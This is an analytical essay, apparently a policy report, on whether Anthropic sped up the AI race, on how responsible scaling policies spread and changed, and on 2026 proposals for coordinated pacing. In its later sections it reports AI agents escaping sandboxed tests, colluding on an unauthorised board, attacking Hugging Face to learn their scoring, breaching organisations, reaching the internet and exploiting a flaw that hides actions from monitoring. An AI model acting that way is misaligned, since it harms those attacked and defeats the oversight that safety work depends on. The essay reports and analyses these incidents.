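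Safety research also contributed to the speed-up. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published the method of training models on human ratings, which later made language models much easier to sell. Anthropic maintains that this was real safety research and that its later safety methods depended on it. That may well be right, but the research still had this commercial effect.

GPT-3 is the best-supported case of speeding up the race, but OpenAI and people who later founded Anthropic are responsible for it, not Anthropic itself.

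### The first Claude and ChatGPT

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had trained the first Claude, but Amodei decided not to release it. According to NDTV, he has since said the company was worried that a release would "kick off an arms race". OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Google's leaders declared a "code red" and later merged the company's two main AI groups. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei says he suspects that waiting was right but that it's "not totally clear-cut". The article says the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

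This is good evidence that Anthropic was trying not to speed up the race, and it shows how little one company's restraint can achieve when another is three months behind. But OpenAI was that close partly because Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3 there.

Training Claude may have put pressure on OpenAI even though Anthropic kept the model private. Inside Retail reports that a person familiar with ChatGPT's launch recalled that staff suddenly had "to ship this in two weeks". One participant in a forum discussion guessed that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but gave this only about a 30 per cent chance, and nobody has confirmed it.

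OpenAI doesn't seem to have expected a race when it released ChatGPT. Its staff called the chatbot a "low key research preview", according to Barrington Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023). Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some of them doubted it would succeed, because a chatbot from Meta had flopped months earlier. This is a problem for any policy of withholding only the releases that would speed up rivals, because the developer may not know in advance which ones will.

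### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports this along with a similar impression from the writer Gwern. Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones.

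Anthropic then released Claude 3 in March 2024, announcing that the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* accused the company of misleading its investor. In another discussion, an Anthropic employee replied that even before joining, he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, not as a promise to stay behind. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* accepts that there was no firm public commitment, and *Core Views* says only that Anthropic did not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

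It is hard to dismiss two people who came away with much the same impression, particularly since that impression would have reassured an investor worried about safety. But even if Anthropic broke a promise, that wouldn't show that Claude 3 sped up the race. Claude 3 was only slightly ahead of the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and behind a later version of GPT-4 on some tests, so its direct effect on rivals was probably small. The change of policy mattered more, because it left Anthropic free to take a larger lead when it could.

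### Reasoning models and coding

OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 shows more clearly how one developer's success redirects another. In this case the safety-focused company, Anthropic, followed OpenAI. Around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early results, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, according to three people who spoke to reporters for Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

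DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 so quickly that it had probably already been working on the idea. But many researchers can be experimenting with an idea before anyone is willing to spend heavily on it, and a working product from OpenAI gave executives a reason to spend.

The positions reversed in late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI moved more resources into its own coding product, Codex, Daily Sabah reports. Some of those resources presumably came from other projects, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI advanced faster overall. But coding tools help people build the next model, so extra competition over them is more likely to speed up AI research than competition over, say, shopping assistants.

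Anthropic's own research has accelerated. METR's estimate of a doubling is based on the company's internal capability index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). According to Infobae, METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

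METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Neither figure shows whether Anthropic caused other developers to speed up.

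The stated aim of Anthropic's redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was to avoid speeding up other developers, so Anthropic must believe that its rivals would move faster if they knew how it works. Even with the redactions, rivals can still tell that using AI to build AI is working.

### What Chinese developers learned from Claude

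One reason Zarkesh gives for thinking Anthropic accelerated the race is that it sped up China "through distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He doesn't estimate the effect. The scale of the copying Anthropic alleges suggests that Chinese developers thought Claude's answers were worth considerable effort to get, but it doesn't show how much their models improved as a result.

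Without Claude, the same developers could have tried to copy OpenAI's models, so only what they gained from Claude beyond what they would have gained from OpenAI's models counts against Anthropic. Distillation also helps followers catch up more than it helps anyone advance the frontier. The indirect effect may be larger, because a shorter American lead gives American companies and politicians another reason to hurry. Anthropic tries to stop the copying, but anyone who buys access to a model can see its answers and could use them to train another.

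### How long the leads lasted

The table gives some dated examples of one developer reaching a capability and another roughly matching it.

| Earlier model | Later model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First Claude, kept private from summer 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 3 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3, March 2024 | About 12 months |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's reasoning model, January 2025 | About 4 months |
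| Mythos, which Anthropic had by February 2026 | GLM-5.3, close on cyber exploits by October 2026 | About 8 months |

These gaps aren't strictly comparable, because two start when Anthropic had a model and two when OpenAI released one, and because Mythos and GLM-5.3 were close at only one skill. Public rankings also leave out models that companies haven't released. By October 2026, Anthropic had trained three such models in about four months. These models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed, which someone looking only at public models could argue, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

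How far a model appears to move the frontier also depends on the test. The research group Epoch combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outsiders' estimates put Mythos on Epoch's existing trend, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks that a model does by itself. So Anthropic may have moved the frontier in the skills most useful for AI research without moving it much on average.

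### Whether the lost time was worth it

Anthropic's defenders can say that rivals were close behind, so the world lost little time, and that Anthropic used the time for safety work. The first claim needs evidence that the rivals were already heading in the same direction, because the gap before they caught up shows only the minimum speed-up. That evidence is fairly good for reasoning models and poor for GPT-3.

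The second half of the argument depends on when the speed-up happened. If Amodei is right that alignment researchers could learn little from early models, then losing a year around 2020 did their work little harm. Losing a year now, when he thinks the models are worth studying, would set them back a great deal. His argument is a much better defense of the early scaling than of doubling the pace in 2026. It also covers only research. Governments could have used the early years to write laws and train inspectors, although TIME points out that ChatGPT was what got regulators to pay attention.

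Critics reply that the rivals were close because of safety-minded people. According to Barrington Hills Observer, each time worried founders split off to start another company, they created more competition and pushed everyone to go faster. Their staff also carried ideas between companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly a research lead on OpenAI's safety team, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling up language models. ChatGPT also gave investors an example. A Chinese researcher told Hao that before its release, no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an expensive and ill-defined project. Liron Shapira, a safety commentator quoted by Albergotti, makes a moral version of the point, saying that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

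This reply is persuasive about the years up to 2022, when few people with money believed in large language models. It is weaker for 2026, when Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would keep building models regardless of what Anthropic did. But some critics think that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, everyone else would need an extra five to ten years. The quick progress of DeepSeek and GLM doesn't refute this estimate, because their developers had leaders to follow and might advance more slowly without them.

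### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence about the early episodes would be dated internal plans from the companies. Google's would show whether it had scheduled a chatbot before November 2022, and OpenAI's would show whether anyone mentioned Claude when the company ordered staff to ship ChatGPT in two weeks. DeepSeek's training records would show how much it had done before o1 appeared. Such documents could become public, as some of OpenAI's early emails already have through Musk's lawsuit.

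METR or another evaluator could measure the recent pace at OpenAI and Google with the same method it used at Anthropic. If all three sped up at the same time in late 2025, a shared cause such as better coding models would be the more likely explanation. If OpenAI and Google sped up only after the Claude Code update, and their records showed that they had reassigned staff in response, Anthropic would bear more of the responsibility.

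Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small experiment of the opposite kind. If OpenAI and Google keep to their schedules while Anthropic waits, Anthropic's presence probably adds less pressure than Zarkesh believes, and if they slow down, it probably adds more. Six weeks may be too short to tell, especially since OpenAI has also been pausing for its own reasons, and a six-month delay would be a much better test.

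## Whether safety practices spread and commitments hold

The argument for a careful company at the frontier depends on its safety practices spreading to rivals and surviving once they become expensive. The best test case is the responsible scaling policy, a developer's published rules on which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. Anthropic published the first one, a set of "if, then" rules, in September 2023. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft before going any further. It called the tiers of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

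### How the policies spread

Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Both could have been copying Anthropic, but some of the similarity may come from a common source, because the idea wasn't Anthropic's alone. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, well before he joined Anthropic.

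Governments were also pushing companies to adopt safety policies. Before the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish theirs. The week before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was writing such a policy. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, four days before the second summit, in Seoul.

In Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the first half of that February, and xAI published a draft. These four companies had more than a year to follow Anthropic's example but did so only when the deadline arrived, so the deadline probably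 influenced them more than the example did.

Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. They count 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. Since 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments, at least four of them hadn't produced such a framework by March 2026, a year after the deadline.

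California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act now require frontier developers to publish documents like these. Karnofsky thinks this happened because lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, Anthropic helped make these laws possible. But he also concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. Companies still largely decide what to put in their frameworks.

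SB 53 also requires companies to comply with the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. This framework is legally enforceable but weaker than Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which covers more but is voluntary. As Calvin complained, the compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use of models.

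### A practice that spread and one that didn't

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT Agent two months later, but its own framework already called for stronger safeguards once a model became that capable in biology. Its models were reaching that point at about the same time as Anthropic's, so OpenAI would probably have added some filter anyway. Anthropic may have had more influence on the filters' quality, though Amodei's complaint that competitors advertise looser ones suggests that this influence was limited.

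Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control hadn't spread, as far as Amodei knew when he wrote the October reply that Zvi reproduces. Rivals have less reason to copy that refusal than to install a filter against weapons misuse. A company whose model helps someone make a weapon could face lawsuits and public anger, so it has its own reason to install a filter. But when Anthropic turns a customer away, a rival that still sells to such companies can gain that customer. The race to the top should therefore work much better for practices like filters than for practices like refusing sales, and a pause is more like refusing sales.

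### How well companies keep their promises

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and nine more signed later. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies at zero.

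If a company scored zero, outsiders had no way to check whether it had kept its promise. It may still have had security, since companies have some reason not to describe their defences.

In October 2024 Anthropic also reviewed its own first year under the policy and found four shortcomings, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its updates page. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed the tasks in a test of how well models act on their own, although its policy could be read as requiring an update first. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, which could make the model look less dangerous than it was. In one field, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

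Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk, which seems fair. But in half the cases, it responded partly by relaxing the standard it had missed. The new version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the specific safety margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, since the shorter interval had forced teams to rush and nobody could yet predict margins with confidence.

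Karnofsky offers better evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behaviour. He believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get around safeguards. That work needed help from researchers, engineers who run the products, staff who deal with annoyed customers, and other companies that sell access to Claude. Many of these people had other priorities, but a public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort, which makes his account more believable.

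### The exits in the policies

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

From the start, however, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions, though only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception to cover cases where another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and lobby the US government to act.

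OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic broadened its own escape clause six months before OpenAI adopted one, so it is hard to describe OpenAI's clause as a less careful company starting a race to the bottom. OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic either, because METR had recommended escape clauses when it introduced the idea of such safety policies in 2023. METR worried that the policies would slow down only the cautious companies. The clauses address that worry, but they also make each company's promise depend on the conduct of its least careful competitor.

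Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, when it narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Claude 4 Opus became the first model to trigger ASL-3 that same month. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated company insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that terrorists were more likely to get help from a widely shared jailbreak. This may be correct, but suspicion is understandable because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it came due.

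### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moves strong protection against state-backed thieves into the second group, along with the requirement for a strong argument that a highly capable model won't cause catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

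Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first, which Tegmark complained about, is when it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will wait until it can do the same. It also promised a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival introduces, if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model for this.

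"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. For AI research, it means a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. That sounded remote in February. In November, METR estimated a doubling in Anthropic's pace. The estimate uses a different baseline, so it doesn't show that the company has crossed its threshold, but it suggests the threshold is close enough for these conditions to matter soon.

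In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it will publicly grade itself, though it says the goals are not hard commitments.

According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had been pushing for it for about a year, says that the higher safety levels seemed to require defences against state-backed attackers, and that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would reach those levels within two years. The research institute RAND says that stopping the best-resourced attackers is "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could keep the promise only by pausing,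 perhaps for years, or by limiting its models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

Karnofsky also thought that a pause wouldn't persuade anyone. The policy's designers had imagined a point at which a company could show the world that its models were dangerous. Anthropic instead found a large grey zone in which it could no longer show that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that its models would help with biological weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large laboratory trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that they would. He feared that people would treat a pause in these conditions as a false alarm.

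His third reason concerns honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher lines would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic gave way to it. Version 3.0 relieves that pressure by removing most of the consequences of such a declaration. I find this his most persuasive argument for changing the policy, but it also supports the critics' theory of motivated reasoning, since it comes from someone inside the company who felt commercial pressure on a judgement about safety.

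### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so its defenders can say that the policy allowed for what it did. The critics answer that its staff led people to believe something else. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person could not have read the policy.

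Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, describes similar conversations in the forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. By his account, they contrasted this with Anthropic's vaguer assurances about not pushing the frontier.

Hubinger replied that he had said only that the lines were clear, and that a company can later move clear lines. This is technically true, but people who ask when a company will pause want to know what it will do, and they can't learn that from a rule its leaders can rewrite. Hubinger does now say that people should have less faith in the original plan, because it depended on governments turning the policies into law.

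Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He is less sure how much harm this did, and notes that few critics have given specifics about who promised what to whom and what people decided as a result. It is reasonable to ask for those specifics, but private conversations about whether to take a job seldom leave records, and Habryka has at least described some of his.

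Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but says the company should still answer for having made the promise. Zvi agrees, and considers it more honest to drop a promise openly than to break it quietly just before a release. He worries that "you should see one of the other guys" will now excuse almost any risk. He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

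Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, then warmed to the new version. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. They also think Anthropic was never very likely to pause.

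According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to the same behaviour, but the old one put the burden on Anthropic to justify going ahead. To weaken its safeguards under that rule, the company would have had to say publicly that its own models were part of a serious danger. Under the new policy it can report the danger in a document that, they point out, won't provoke the same reaction.

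The new version is also hard to reconcile with the promise made in Seoul not to deploy a model at all if its risks stayed above the company's limits. That promise had no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful.

Anthropic also removed its references to cyber operations, a danger it had monitored but not made a formal category. Williams and Freund guessed that the company no longer expected such attacks to be catastrophic. According to Amodei, Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, that same month. By the end of the summer, hacking by AI models had forced both Anthropic and OpenAI to halt some of their work.

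### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents in an environment it believed was sealed. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to Fortune and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

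METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents separate, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. That motive is less sinister than a plan to escape human control, but it is still worrying that so many agents attacked a company for such a small reason.

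OpenAI then announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) it uses to prepare its latest models for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing. If OpenAI keeps the monitoring at that level, the overhead will in time exceed what it gave up in the two-week pause.

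On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. Even a short pause can therefore produce useful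 safety work if the company has a plan for it.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

### Restraint before harm or after it

The table lists the halts, including Anthropic's delay in November.

| What stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|
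| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release, August | Two weeks, with the largest run held until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, August | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models breached three organisations |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
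| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | Worrying internal tests |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model, November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The first three halts came after something had gone wrong. Halting was better than carrying on, but a company in that position also has to reassure customers, regulators and its own staff. The August pause didn't stop OpenAI from selling its best model either. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run.

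Astra's release does show that a safety framework had some effect. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model was its first to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, and the company gave only a small group of testers full access to the model's hacking skills. The "if, then" rule worked, but it led to a more careful release two days later.

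GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of restraint under pressure. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and held the model back before it hurt any customers. This is how a safety policy should work, though two escapes in three months had made OpenAI unusually alert, and we can't know what the company would have done with the same test results in June. The commercial sacrifice was also modest, because by mid-November OpenAI already had GPT-6.2 Astra, which was roughly level with Anthropic's best model.

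Anthropic's November delay is the only halt that didn't follow an incident or a failed test of the model concerned. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy had made explicit in April that the company remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Amodei presents the delay as one of several "voluntary and unilateral actions". It is therefore evidence for trusting Anthropic's leaders, not evidence that a written commitment can bind them. It also probably doesn't count as the extended pause that would make Zvi admit he was wrong.

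Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of this sort of policy. The companies have since stopped more often than most people would have expected, but his prediction has held. Each halt lasted weeks, and most were responses to events that had already embarrassed the company.

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The article also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. If the voluntary policies were meant to lead to laws, such lobbying undermines their purpose.

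### What has happened since October

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had published the results of a pilot review carried out earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but that METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the Hugging Face attack was evidently part of a wider problem.

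OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new rules under which the company trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use that involves tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

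Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat Anthropic's retreat in February as permission to weaken their own rules. Most of OpenAI's changes since the summer have instead made its rules stricter. Anthropic deserves little credit, since the obvious cause was the attack on Hugging Face. An industry can evidently adopt stricter practices quickly after a public failure, but this is reassuring only if the first failures are small enough to learn from.

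Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has also kept changing. By July it had reached version 3.4, the fourth revision since the rewrite just over four months earlier. Some of these changes strengthened it. Since April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

### Which promises have lasted

Frontier developers have mostly kept their promises to publish safety frameworks and test results, and several governments now require them to. Companies also tend to keep safeguards they have already built. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 didn't lower any of Anthropic's existing protections, and the company's biology filters are still strict enough to frustrate paying customers.

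The promises that didn't hold were about the future. Anthropic had promised to pause at a danger level it hadn't yet reached, and had led people to expect defences that nobody yet knew how to build. These promises required no sacrifice when Anthropic made them, but by the time it came close to having to keep them, doing so would have meant losing its place at the frontier. Karnofsky concludes that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals. That will probably produce more safety work from day to day, but it doesn't cover the case people worry about most, in which the necessary safeguards aren't achievable in time.

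Williams and Freund suggest some promises that fall between the two. Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Outsiders could easily check whether it had kept either promise, and neither would make it lose the race.

The halts of 2026 show that companies will sometimes stop without having promised to. But a halt that depends on the judgement of a company's leaders at the time is less useful to everyone else than a reliable one. In the race models, a careful developer makes its rivals safer only if they believe it won't cut corners on safety, and OpenAI can't plan around a pause that Anthropic might not make.

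## Whether rival developers can slow down together

OpenAI could plan around a pause by Anthropic if both companies had agreed to one and each could check that the other was keeping to it. Much of the wider dispute depends on whether such an agreement is possible. If rivals can agree to slow down, a developer can no longer defend its speed by saying that someone worse would carry on. Otherwise, even sincere leaders will feel they have to keep going, as critics such as Tegmark say they already do. The companies use the word "pacing" for what they might agree on, which is deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

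### From the employees' letter to the November essays

Three years earlier, in May 2023, Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised this idea in a note on governing superintelligence. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, they suggested that companies might agree to limit the growth in AI capability. But that same year Altman criticised an open letter in favour of a six-month pause, because he thought it missed most of the technical detail.

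In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if that became necessary. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter, which was easy because it didn't ask either company to slow down yet.

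Events moved faster in September. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps alongside other companies, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

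1. Each frontier company lets in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed, and Musk and Hassabis supported the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of those measures slows development, though they might make a slowdown easier to check.

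The companies kept releasing stronger models that autumn. Then on 22 November Pachocki published years of OpenAI's internal measurements and proposed that developers use them to set a common limit. Eight days later Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had delayed its next training run and setting out five principles for a law covering frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of them:

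1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators employee-like access.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
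5. Regulators can block models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match.

These principles go well beyond the draft bill that leaked in October. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he includes a speed limit on self-improvement. Zvi strongly agrees about state law but doubts that the risk reports and tests would be effectively enforced, and he cites Anthropic's weaker compliance framework as a warning.

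Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they argue for limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This is close to Amodei's fifth principle. The main disagreements are over how to measure capability and whether companies should start by agreeing among themselves or wait for a law.

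### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers measure perplexity on text that the model didn't see in training. They record the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that came next. The average of −log p over all the tokens is the log-perplexity, or loss, which would be 0 for a perfect predictor. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

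In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A newer model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. He expects more surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, the newer model gave it about 47 per cent, and the range that worries him starts at about 50 per cent.

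Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. So developers can tell from the loss that a new ability is probably coming, but not which one.

### How a shared limit would work, and what it would miss

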